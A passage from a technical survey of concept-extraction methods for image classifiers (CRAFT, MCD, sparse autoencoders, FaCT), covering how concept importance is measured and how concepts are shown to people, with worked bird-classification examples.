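CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, also uses NMF, but each row of its table comes from a random crop of a photograph. CRAFT enlarges the crop to full size and averages its activations over the grid. Many networks are trained on enlarged crops, so these crops should be closer to their training data than segments surrounded by grey. Fel and colleagues also argue that ICE's concepts are tied to position, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. This criticism seems too strong, because ICE puts the vectors from all positions into one table without recording where they came from. It should separate the two only if the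 network's activations for them differ.

The choice of photographs also matters. To explain the class "police van", ACE uses photographs that people have labelled as police vans, while CRAFT uses those that the network classifies as police vans, including its mistakes. Fel and colleagues chose this because they want to explain the network rather than the labels. CRAFT would therefore include a photograph like the astronaut that the network took for a shovel among its shovels.

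CRAFT mainly adds a way to split a concept that people can't make sense of. A classifier's activations for images of the same class become more alike in later layers, which helps the last layer separate the classes but also blends different patterns into one. A concept from a late layer may then look like a jumble. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of this concept, records their activations at an earlier layer, where the patterns may still be separate, and applies NMF again to those activations. This gives a handful of sub-concepts, which the user can split further in the same way.

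XNN had no way to separate features merged into one x-feature, such as the woodpecker's red spot and stripes. Recursive splitting might separate them, and there is some evidence that it helps. When Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with its sub-concept or with the larger concept, about three in four chose the sub-concept. But someone still has to notice that a concept is a mixture, which is unlikely if they have seen only male woodpeckers.

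NMF does not always have a single best answer, either. Suppose the table contains only three patches, (2, 6, 1), (2, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 2). All three are mixtures of the forehead (2, 0, 1) and the feathers (0, 3, 0). But we can also use the patches (2, 6, 1) and (4, 3, 2) as the concepts, because adding a third of each gives (2, 3, 1). Both pairs rebuild the table exactly and use no negative numbers, but each concept in the second pair mixes forehead and feathers.

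If the table includes one patch that shows only the forehead and another that shows only the feathers, only the scale of each concept remains ambiguous, which is a good reason to use many varied crops. Two markings that always appear side by side will still be hard to separate. Rare classes are also a problem, because Fel and colleagues warn that CRAFT needs enough images of a class to find relevant concepts. CUB has few photographs of each species, and cropping them adds rows to the table without adding new birds.

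### Concepts with more than one direction

In all the methods so far, a concept is a single point or direction in the space of activations. In Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, a concept can also be a plane or a larger subspace.

One direction may be too few to represent a concept because the same thing can look different from one image to the next. A bird's head might give the activations (1, 0, 0) from the front and (0, 1, 0) from the side, with mixtures of the two for views in between. Methods that use single directions can either treat front and side as separate concepts or use the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0), which accounts for only half of the squared length of either vector. The plane that contains both directions also contains every view in between, so it can represent "head" as one concept that varies. ACE's wavy, calm and shiny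 seas may be another example.

MCD looks for such subspaces in two steps. Like ICE, it starts with the activation vectors at each grid position, from either a single class or the whole training set. In the first step, it tries to write each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. A vector in the "head" plane needs at most two others from that plane, while rebuilding it from feather or background vectors would usually take more. MCD links each vector to the ones used to rebuild it, then divides the vectors into groups with many links inside them. This technique, sparse subspace clustering, can group vectors that are far apart, as long as they share a subspace. In the second step, MCD applies PCA to each group to find the main directions in which its vectors lie, and estimates from the data how many directions to keep.

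MCD puts whatever the concepts don't capture into a remainder at right angles to all of them. Any activation vector then splits in exactly one way into a piece for each concept and a piece for the remainder. At the last hidden layer, multiplying each piece by the class weights gives contributions that add up to the logit, apart from a constant. In one photograph of a police van, MCD found five concepts that looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building, and tyres. All five raised the logit, and only the remainder, which was mostly background, lowered it.

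The remainder also provides a measure of how much the concepts cover. Let w be the vector of weights for a class and w⊥ the part of it that lies in the remainder. Vielhaben and colleagues define completeness as

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

A score of 0.5 means that the concepts cover half of the squared length of the weight vector w. They may account for more or less than half of the logit or of the correct predictions, since images may vary little in some of the directions that w contains.

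On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed 4.8 concepts per class on average to reach this score, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. (Vielhaben and colleagues label the PCA baseline "ICE", but it is not the NMF version that Zhang and colleagues recommend.) Each MCD concept has about 44 dimensions, however, so MCD uses around 210 directions per class, more than PCA. Having fewer concepts gives a viewer less to look at, but a heatmap of an MCD concept shows only how strong the concept is at each position, so it can't distinguish two patches that have the same strength but lie in quite different directions within the subspace.

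The number of concepts needed also depends on the network. Vielhaben and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks that had the same design but were trained differently. Five concepts gave a completeness of 0.89 for the older network and 0.49 for the newer one.

PCA also did worse because it forces its directions to be at right angles to one another, which produced one broad concept and many that hardly appeared in any image. For a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, but PCA did not. The parts of a dog occur together, and there is no reason for a network to store them at right angles, so it makes sense that a method works better when it lets related concepts overlap. XNN's pull-away term also encourages right angles, but as a penalty rather than a requirement.

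### More concepts than units

All of these methods describe a layer with fewer concepts than it has units, at least when applied to one class. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn a dictionary with many times more entries than the layer has units.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A network probably has more patterns to represent than units, and it can fit them in by giving each pattern a direction across several units. Take a layer with two units and three patterns: a red forehead at (1, 0), a wheel at (0, 1) and sand at (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is active for both red foreheads and sand, so neither name alone describes it. No set of two concepts can fix this, because the patterns lie in three different directions.

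A dictionary with three entries can have one for each pattern, but then a patch can be described in more than one way. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean sand, or 0.7 of forehead plus 0.7 of wheel, and both descriptions reproduce them exactly. An SAE is trained to use few active entries, so it would describe the patch as sand. This works as long as most patches contain only a few of the patterns in the dictionary. A patch that showed a bird's forehead next to a wheel would give similar activations, and the SAE would describe it as sand too.

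An SAE learns the dictionary from examples. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows. For an activation vector v, an encoder E computes the strength of each dictionary entry, and a decoder D rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = D·z + b

Here b is a vector of constants that the SAE learns, and σ is a function that sets many strengths to zero, for example all the negative ones. Each column of D is one entry of the dictionary, and these entries are the SAE's concepts. Training minimises

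‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all the strengths. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps the strengths low, which pushes most of them to zero. In the example, sand costs 1 and the mixture of forehead and wheel costs 1.4. A higher λ means fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Many newer SAEs do without this penalty and simply keep the k highest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

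The user chooses the layer, the size of the dictionary, how sparse the descriptions should be, and the training images. The method uses neither class labels nor logits, so one dictionary works for every class, but an entry may represent something that doesn't affect the classification. XNN's designers found the same problem in an autoencoder that only rebuilds the layer.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINO

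Most of the work on images in 2025 and 2026 trains SAEs on large general-purpose encoders instead of classifiers such as VGG19, which earlier work used. These encoders include CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and the DINO family (DINOv2, DINOv3), which learned from images alone. Both are usually vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and compute a vector for each.

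*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained an SAE on the patch vectors of a CLIP model, using ImageNet photographs and a dictionary many times larger than the layer. Each concept has a strength at every patch, which gives a rough outline of where it appears, and averaging over the patches gives its strength for the whole image. The paper used these concepts to study collections of photographs and found, for example, that about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet are on a beach and only 15% are underwater.

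An SAE finds different features in different encoders. According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), CLIP has features for patterns specific to certain countries, such as landmarks and sporting events, and features that respond to the same thing across different visual styles. The paper contrasts these with DINOv2's features and attributes the difference to CLIP's training on language.

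To examine the quality of the entries more closely, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on a CLIP layer, 64 times the number of units in the layer. They gave each entry a name from the labelled concepts of Network Dissection and scored how well the name fitted. Then they tested whether each entry could steer a language model that receives CLIP's output. They showed the model a blank white image, set the entry to a fixed strength, asked what was in the picture and compared the answer with the entry's name.

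Only about 19% of the entries scored above average on both tests, and 36% scored below average on both. The two scores are only weakly related. About 39% of the entries scored above average for their names and 44% for steering, so we would expect 17% to score above average on both if the scores were unrelated. A clear name is therefore a poor guide to what an entry does. But "above average" is a relative standard, and an entry may steer badly partly because its name is wrong.

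A large dictionary doesn't guarantee wide coverage. Although Kulkarni and colleagues trained their SAE on ImageNet, the names they assigned included only 55% and 73% of the concepts in two lists made for ImageNet, compared with 96% of those in the shorter Network Dissection list.

They solve this by removing the least useful entries and adding concepts that the user names in advance. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines named and free entries, and uses other AI models to supply the labels and outlines for the named ones. These hybrids are easier to query, but only the free entries are extracted concepts.

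### Fish, insects and birds

Photographs of species are a better test for this topic because the useful differences are small. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE trained on DINOv3's activations for 56,300 photographs of fish. Experts had outlined ten body parts in a separate set of 4,600 photographs. Some of the SAE's entries closely matched these parts, though it was trained without the outlines.

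Parts that covered many patches were much easier to find than rare ones. This is a problem for look-alike species, because the mark that distinguishes them may be a small spot on the bill. The paper suggests collecting more data, choosing images with the rare parts in mind, or designing algorithms that learn rare patterns more efficiently.

*Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses an SAE in a system that labels the physical traits of organisms in photographs. The SAE's dictionary has 24,576 entries, 32 times the number of units in the DINOv2 layer it reads. Before choosing DINOv2, the researchers compared it with CLIP on 1,000 species from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images. They predicted the species in each test image from the training images with the most similar activations. The predictions were right 41% of the time with DINOv2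 and 25% with CLIP.

This comparison covers only the encoders, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the concepts, because no dictionary can recover the difference between two species if the encoder gives them nearly the same activations. CLIP is more popular for SAEs because its link to text makes concepts easier to name, but it seems weaker at fine distinctions between insects. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* reports dictionary entries that match birds' markings, and changing those entries changed the predicted species.

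### Choosing a method

The methods differ by orders of magnitude in how many concepts they produce, and also differ in how well those concepts can replace the activations.

| Method | What a concept is | Number of concepts | Rebuilding the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | A cluster of segments | At most 25 per class | Not possible |
| ICE | A direction without negative entries | 5–50 per class | Approximate, with a measured effect on the output |
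| CRAFT | The same, with optional sub-concepts | Set by the user | Approximate |
| MCD | A subspace, about 44 directions on average | About 5 per class for a completeness of 0.5 | Exact if the remainder is included |
| SAE | One entry of a dictionary | 24,576 and 65,536 in two recent cases, for all classes together | Approximate |

Less is known about stability. K-means, NMF and SAEs all start from a guess and improve it step by step, so a different start can lead to different concepts. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs of CRAFT in their faithfulness experiments, but they point out that there is no formal guarantee, and similar scores do not prove that the concepts were the same. In the example with three patches, one run could return forehead and feathers and another could return two blends of them, both with zero error. SAEs allow even more solutions, because a dictionary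 larger than the layer can describe the same vector exactly in many ways, and only sparsity narrows them down. Someone who has studied one set of concepts may have to start again after retraining.

The work for the viewer grows with the number of concepts. Ten NMF concepts for each CUB species would make 2,000 in total. At a minute each, someone could look through them all in about 33 hours, or through those for the four gulls in 40 minutes. Kulkarni and colleagues' 65,536 entries would take nearly 1,100 hours, or 27 working weeks. Only a few entries are active at a time, so a viewer doesn't need to inspect them all to understand one photograph, but still has to work out what those few mean. Ding and colleagues describe the usual practice as finding the images that activate an entry most strongly and guessing what those images have in common. Choi and Lim use GPT-4o, a model that handles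 both images and text, to write the descriptions. This saves most of the labour, but the descriptions may be poor in fields its training data barely covers.

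## Does the network use the concepts that are extracted?

A concept can look clear in example images and still have no effect on the classification, because most extraction methods choose concepts that help reconstruct a layer's activations. Photographs of gulls will probably yield a concept such as "open water", because water fills half of many of the pictures, but the example images can't show whether the water raises the gull logit.

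### Reading a concept and changing it

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes two directions that people often treat as one. The decoding direction is used to measure how much of a concept a patch contains. The encoding direction is the direction in which the activations move when the patch contains more of that concept.

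Suppose a layer has two units, and each part of water in a patch adds (1, 0) to the activations while each part of brightness adds (1, 1). A patch with α parts of water and β parts of brightness then has the activations (α + β, β). Subtracting the second from the first gives α, so the decoding direction (1, −1) detects water perfectly. Suppose also that the gull logit is the activation of the second unit, β, which water doesn't affect. Someone who took the derivative of the logit along the decoding direction would get −1 and conclude that water lowers the gull logit. The derivative along the encoding direction, (1, 0), is correctly zero.

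Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the directions in pairs. They estimate the encoding direction from the decoder's readings z over many patches x, as cov(x, z) / var(z). To test for influence, they move the activations along the encoding direction and compare the change in class probability with the change produced by random directions. Their training also uses the network's later layers, so that patches on which a concept detector is uncertain tend to leave the classifier uncertain too. This favours concepts that affect the output.

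### Ways to measure importance

When the rest of the network is a weighted sum, concept importance is simple to calculate. If u is the amount of a concept, w its direction and c the vector of class weights, then

contribution = u × (w · c)

In the earlier goldfinch example, one part of red forehead added 4 to the logit and one part of golden feathers added 1.5. A patch with one part of forehead and four parts of feathers therefore gets 4 from the forehead and 6 from the feathers.

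The derivative along a concept direction, ∇h · w, does not include the amount of the concept. Here it is 4 for the red forehead and 1.5 for the gold feathers, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are valid, because a little more red would raise the score faster than a little more gold, but gold accounts for more of the patch's current score. TCAV counts only how often the derivative is positive, so both concepts would score 1.

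At earlier layers, the derivative changes from image to image. Fel and colleagues argue that it also becomes noisier the farther the layer is from the output, and they use total Sobol indices with CRAFT instead. They multiply the amount of each concept by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and compute the output Y. The index for concept k is

S_k = E[Var(Y | all the other M)] / Var(Y)

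They hold the other concepts fixed, measure how much the output varies when only concept k changes, average this over many settings of the others, and divide by the total variance. The result includes effects that concept k has only in combination with others. For the goldfinch patch, Y = 4M₁ + 6M₂, so the results are 16/52 for the first concept and 36/52 for the second.

| Measure | Red forehead | Golden feathers |
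|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 4 | 1.5 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution | 4 | 6 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.31 | 0.69 |

ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), starts from the whole set of concepts. It uses a completeness score, which compares the accuracy P_C that the concept amounts alone allow with the network's own accuracy P_f:

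η = (P_C − a) / (P_f − a)

Here a is the accuracy of random guessing, which, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains, sets the bottom of the scale to 0. To obtain P_C, researchers train a mapping from the concept amounts back to activations and run the result through the remaining layers. If a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, the concepts allow 62% and guessing gives 0.5%, completeness is 0.77. (Vielhaben and colleagues use the same word for a different quantity, the share of the class weights that their concepts cover.)

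ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the m concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff:

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of concepts that leaves out concept i. It equals the average rise in completeness from adding i, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time. The shares add up to the completeness of the full set. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that learning the mapping can take a long time.

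Completeness measures whether the prediction can be recovered from the concepts, which doesn't show that the network uses them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* proves that, for one yes-or-no concept and two classes, the accuracy term in the score depends only on how well the concept predicts the output. Suppose a network labels half of its images "gull", and water appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Water then gets an accuracy term of 0.9, even if the network uses only the bird's bill.

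### Removing concepts one by one

To compare importance measures, researchers usually run deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they remove concepts from the rebuilt activations, starting with the one ranked highest, and record the logit after each step. In an insertion test, they start with no concepts and add them in the same order. A good ranking should make the logit fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. Fel and colleagues ran both on more than 100,000 images, and Sobol indices gave steeper curves than TCAV scores. But Sobol indices are computed by scaling concepts down, which is nearly what the deletion test does, so that test favours them.

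These tests compare rankings of a given set of concepts, and their results can be hard to interpret when one concept can substitute for another. Suppose either a red forehead or golden feathers adds 10 to the goldfinch logit, having both adds no more than having one, and the bill adds 2. If all three are present, removing each on its own lowers the logit by 0, 0 and 2, so the bill seems most important. But their Shapley values for the logit are 5, 5 and 2, which rank the bill last. A deletion test that removes concepts in the Shapley order leaves the logit unchanged at the first step and lowers it by 10 at the second.

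A more basic objection is that removing a concept can produce activations that never occur in practice. The later layers were trained on activations from real photographs. If red foreheads and golden feathers always appear together in those photographs, the training included no activations with only one of them, and the logit may fall because the combination is unfamiliar. Fel and colleagues made a similar objection to the grey filling in ACE, but it also applies to setting a concept to zero in CRAFT. The objection matters less at a last layer that only computes a weighted sum, since the effect of removing one concept then doesn't depend on which others are present.

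### Turning the change back into a picture

Researchers can check an intervention by making its effect visible. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the strength of one SAE entry and use a separate decoder to turn the edited activations back into an image. For a patch with activations h, in which the entry has strength z and direction w, they compute

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

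With γ = 1 nothing changes, and γ = 0 removes the entry. Adding only the difference to the original activations keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from altering the picture too. One entry was active on pale tail feathers, so it could have stood for the colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing it turned the tail white.

They tested whether such edited pictures help by asking GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which of two similar photographs activated an entry more. On CUB with DINOv3 activations, the model was right 59.0% of the time with a written description and 64.3% with the images that activated the entry most. Adding the images that activated it least raised this to 70.3%, and adding the edited pictures raised it to 71.4%. The edited pictures helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but never by more than 1.8 points. The images that activated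 the entry least helped much more, and they don't require an image decoder.

The experiments also show how hard it is to change one concept cleanly. When Gu and colleagues edited a patch entry, its measured strength moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. They changed entries in the vector that summarises the whole image by editing several patch entries together, and these moved as intended 87.0% of the time. When they instead changed the summary entries by following the raw gradient, the reconstructed image collapsed and the response got worse once the edit exceeded about 1% of the overall size of the activations. Combining SAE directions kept the response growing up to about 20%. The collapse partly reflects the decoder's limits, but it fits the worry that even a small edit can push activations outside their ordinary range.

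### Building the concepts into the network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by making the concepts part of the network's computation. It inserts an SAE into an image classifier and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so the prediction cannot depend on anything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The classifier has to be a B-cos network, a design without the constant terms that ordinary layers add. Each unit computes a weighted sum and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the input lines up with the weights. For any one image, all the layers after the SAE therefore reduce to a single set of weights, and the logit is exactly

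logit = Σ_k Σ_p W_pk(U) · U_pk

where U_pk is the amount of concept k at position p. Adding up the terms for one concept gives its contribution. In one photograph, a yellow concept accounted for 4.3% of the school bus logit. The same arithmetic runs back to the pixels, so a heatmap of a concept adds up to the concept's activation.

The contributions add up exactly to the output, but because W depends on U, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a unit has weights (0.6, 0.8) and multiplies its weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between input and weights. For concept amounts (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Without the second concept, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 1.08. Removing the second concept therefore lowers the output by 3.92, although its contribution was 3.2.

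Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests on 400 ImageNet photographs. Deleting concepts in the order given by FaCT's contributions produced steeper drops than using gradients or Sobol indices. Sobol indices were at a disadvantage, because with thousands of concepts even a coarse estimate took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. At an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a handful of concepts are active in every image. These concepts probably represent something like the average activation. When the researchers protected them from deletion, FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking. A concept that is always present can evidently get a very high importance score without helping a viewer understand why the network classified a bird as a goldfinch.

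Thirty-eight volunteers looked at sets of ten images and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each set showed a single concept. They rated FaCT's concepts far clearer than individual units of the B-cos network. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. However, the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlights, and low scores tend to rise a little on a second rating anyway. The volunteers also only judged how clear the concepts seemed and did not have to use them.

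FaCT loses little accuracy, under 3 percentage points on ImageNet and under 1 on CUB. However, it explains only the network it is part of. Someone who wants to understand an existing VGG19 or ResNet50 would have to replace it with a different classifier, which may rely on different concepts.

### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find real features, which the measures above take for granted. They made artificial activations, each mixing about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active entries for each input,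 recovered 43%.

Nobody knows the true directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could change only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table shows results for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

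| Test | Fully trained | Near random start | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Predicting a topic or sentiment from one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

In an automated test of how well a short description predicts an entry's activity, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one near its random start scored 0.88. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned anything in training.

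The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first seems. The SAE with fixed directions did clearly worse at rebuilding activations and changing facts. The other was less constrained than "near random" suggests, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees and its encoder was free to learn. Across several layers and models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in about two thirds of the other comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests and don't reject SAEs altogether.

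Their evidence on images is much more limited. They compared trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at example images, without scoring them. Some trained entries were clearer at two of the layers, but many at the other two remained ambiguous. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs trained on birds and everyday objects and found that the usual quality measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, don't correlate with one another or with an automated interpretability score that they checked against people's judgements. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction therefore doesn't ensure concepts that people can understand.

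### Would another run give the same concepts?

It is hard to consider a concept a fixed part of the network if it disappears when researchers retrain the SAE. Researchers can measure this stability by pairing up the entries of two dictionaries and averaging the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues varied how many entries could be active at once and got scores of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one. For TopK SAEs that differ only in their random seed, they quote 0.5 from earlier work on other networks. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the entries match perfectly or that all of them match loosely, and the difference would matter to someone studying a particular entry.

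Different seeds are a stricter test than different settings with the same seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of the training, most directions in one SAE were still close to their random starting points. Two runs with the same starting points could therefore agree because their directions had barely changed.

Changing the layer changes the concepts by design. FaCT's early layers contained curves and patches of colour, and its later ones contained helmets and dogs' muzzles. The concepts also depend on the training images, since SAEs tend to miss rare patterns. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues noticed more background concepts, such as branches and water, on CUB than on ImageNet, but they used a different network for CUB, so the images may not be the only cause.

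Proposed remedies reduce the number of possible solutions. Archetypal SAEs require every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which keeps entries from drifting far from the data. Another remedy, TopK, strictly limits the number of active entries. When all the artificial directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200. But TopK's recovery fell to 43% when the frequencies were uneven, and on the language model its deliberately weakened versions again came close to the trained one. Even a perfectly stable method could return the same misleading concept every time.

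### What a high importance score allows a viewer to conclude

Suppose a tool ranks "red forehead" as the most important concept in a photograph of a goldfinch. If the score comes from removing or scaling concepts, the viewer can conclude that changing this pattern of activations at this layer affects the goldfinch logit more than changing the other concepts' patterns. A high completeness share is weaker evidence that the network uses the concept, because a concept can have a high share just by being correlated with the right answer.

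The name "red forehead" needs separate evidence, such as what happens to the score when someone recolours the forehead in the photograph.

A high score also doesn't mean that the concept separates the goldfinch from similar birds. If the red forehead adds 4 to the goldfinch logit and 4 to the logit of another red-faced finch, it doesn't affect which of the two logits is higher.

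## How are extracted concepts shown to people?

An extracted concept is a list of numbers, such as a row of W in NMF, so people can study it only through pictures or words. We can compare the ways of showing concepts by using an imaginary one that responds strongly to the red patch on a goldfinch's forehead and about 70% as strongly to red berries. It responds only to the colour, not to the eye or bill beside the patch. Nobody would know all this about a real concept in advance, and each display would reveal a different part of it.

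### From an x-feature back to the pixels

The heatmaps for XNN's x-features come from Excitation Backprop (ExcitationBP), a method by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It works like a random walk that starts at one unit and moves back through the layers. At each step, the walk goes from a unit i to one of the units that feed into it. The probability of going to unit j is

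P(j | i) = a_j · w_ji / Σₖ a_k · w_ki

where a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit i. The sum covers only connections with positive weights, and the walk never takes a negative one.

Suppose the red forehead x-feature receives input from three units, with activations of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 3, 4 and −2. The first two products are 6 and 4, so the walk goes to the first unit with probability 0.6 and to the second with probability 0.4. It never goes to the third, although that unit is the most active, because its weight is negative. Repeating this layer by layer gives the probability that the walk visits each unit. The method then adds up the probabilities at each grid position of a chosen convolutional layer to produce the heatmap. Maps from later layers are coarser, so the highlighted area for the forehead might cover the whole head.

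Maps for different units often mark the same part of an image. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also marked the zebra. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version. It computes a second map for an imaginary unit whose incoming weights have the opposite signs, subtracts this map from the first and keeps only the positive values. In the earlier example, the imaginary unit sends the whole walk to the third unit. If the first and third units both respond to the bill, the bill partly cancels out and the red patch stands out more.

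Qi and colleagues used the contrastive version for XNN. They preferred it to two other heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and RISE, because its maps are more detailed and less blurry. Such maps are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

Viewers can also misjudge how strongly part of a photograph activates an x-feature, because Qi and colleagues scale each heatmap separately for each x-feature and photograph. A forehead that barely activates the x-feature can look as bright as one that activates it strongly. To tell the difference, viewers have to read the number above the map, which for the goldfinch was 63.1 for the golden feathers and 15.2 for the red forehead. Neither version marks evidence against a concept, such as green leaves that lower the x-feature's value.

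### CRAFT's concept attribution maps

In CRAFT, a concept is a direction found by NMF, and no unit in the network outputs its amount. For a new image with activations a, CRAFT finds the amounts u by solving

minimise ‖a − u·W‖², with no negative entries in u

To draw a gradient-based heatmap for one concept, Fel and colleagues need to know how the concept's amount, u, changes when a pixel changes. They can use the network to compute how the pixel affects the activations. Computing how the activations affect u is harder because u comes from a step-by-step search, so they use implicit differentiation. The search's solution satisfies certain equations that must still hold after a small change in the activations. They can therefore work out the change in u from these equations without retracing the search.

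In the example from the NMF section, the forehead (2, 0, 1) and the feathers (0, 3, 0) are at right angles, so the amount of forehead in any patch is (2a₁ + a₃)/5. Raising the first activation by 0.1 therefore raises this amount by 0.04. When concepts overlap, the best amount of one of them may be zero, and it may stay zero when the activations change slightly. The pseudo-inverse, the standard shortcut for such problems, gets these cases wrong because it allows negative amounts.

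With this link, any heatmap method can produce a map for a concept instead of a class. Fel and colleagues mostly show maps made with Grad-CAM. Methods that cover parts of the image don't need the derivative, because they can cover the forehead and solve for u again. A concept attribution map therefore has the weaknesses of whichever heatmap method the user picks, while an ExcitationBP map always follows positive connections.

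Fel and colleagues also measured how much the maps help people, using Colin and colleagues' ratio, in which 1 means no better than seeing no explanation. One group saw only examples of CRAFT's concepts, and another saw the maps as well. The maps clearly helped only on huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, and the ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.53. On fossil leaves it went from 1.12 to 1.15, and on two species of fox it stayed below 1, at 0.88 without the maps and 0.87 with them.

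### The images that excite a concept most

The most common display is a row of the images or crops in which a concept is strongest. It needs no computation beyond ranking the images, and people are used to looking at photographs. For the imagined concept, the row would show red foreheads, and most viewers would name the concept correctly within seconds.

Suppose a collection contains 500 crops of foreheads, with strengths between 8 and 10, and 3,000 crops of berries, with strengths between 5 and 7. The top nine crops would all show foreheads, so people who saw only those would miss the berries, even though six out of every seven crops that excite the concept show berries. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention the general worry that extreme examples can leave out anything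 that excites a unit to only 70% of its maximum. Adding a row of crops at middling strengths would reveal the berries with little extra effort.

Photographs also show whatever usually appears with the feature. A goldfinch's red forehead is always next to an eye and a bill, so goldfinch photographs alone can't show that only the red matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face, which nearly always appear together. Images that activate the concept least can help, especially if they include finches without any red.

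### Examples chosen for their effect on the decision

Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in 2023 to show how a concept affects a particular classification. According to *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024), CRP treats each unit as a detector of its own concept and restricts the backward flow of relevance to that unit.

In CRP, relevance means a share of the class score. CRP starts with the goldfinch logit, say 10, and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. If a red-sensitive unit receives 4 and a yellow-sensitive unit receives 6, CRP sets the 6 to zero and passes only the 4 back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels raised the goldfinch score through the red-sensitive unit. XNN uses ExcitationBP starting from the x-feature instead of the class score, so its heatmap would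 be the same whichever class the viewer chose.

CRP can also choose the example images by relevance. Suppose the imagined concept is a single unit at a middle layer, and later layers use its signal only when a bird's head surrounds the red. A bright cluster of berries might then raise the unit's activation to 7 but add nothing to the goldfinch logit, while a faded forehead raises it to only 5 but adds 3 to the logit. Ranking the images by relevance instead of activation would therefore put the forehead ahead of the berries.

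The relevance ranking is better for understanding why the network called a bird a goldfinch, but it makes the unit look more selective than it is, because no berries appear in it. Someone trying to predict mistakes would want to see the berries, since the later layers might fail to rule out a goldfinch when a photograph shows a brown bird among berries. It makes sense to show both rankings and label them.

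The main practical problem is the large number of maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues calculate that CRP produces about 8,000 for a single image in ResNet-34, a fairly small network. They condense these to ten with a method called DCNE.

### Images made to excite a concept

Feature visualisation does away with photographs. It starts with an image of random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation of a unit, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. If f(x) is the activation for image x, each step is

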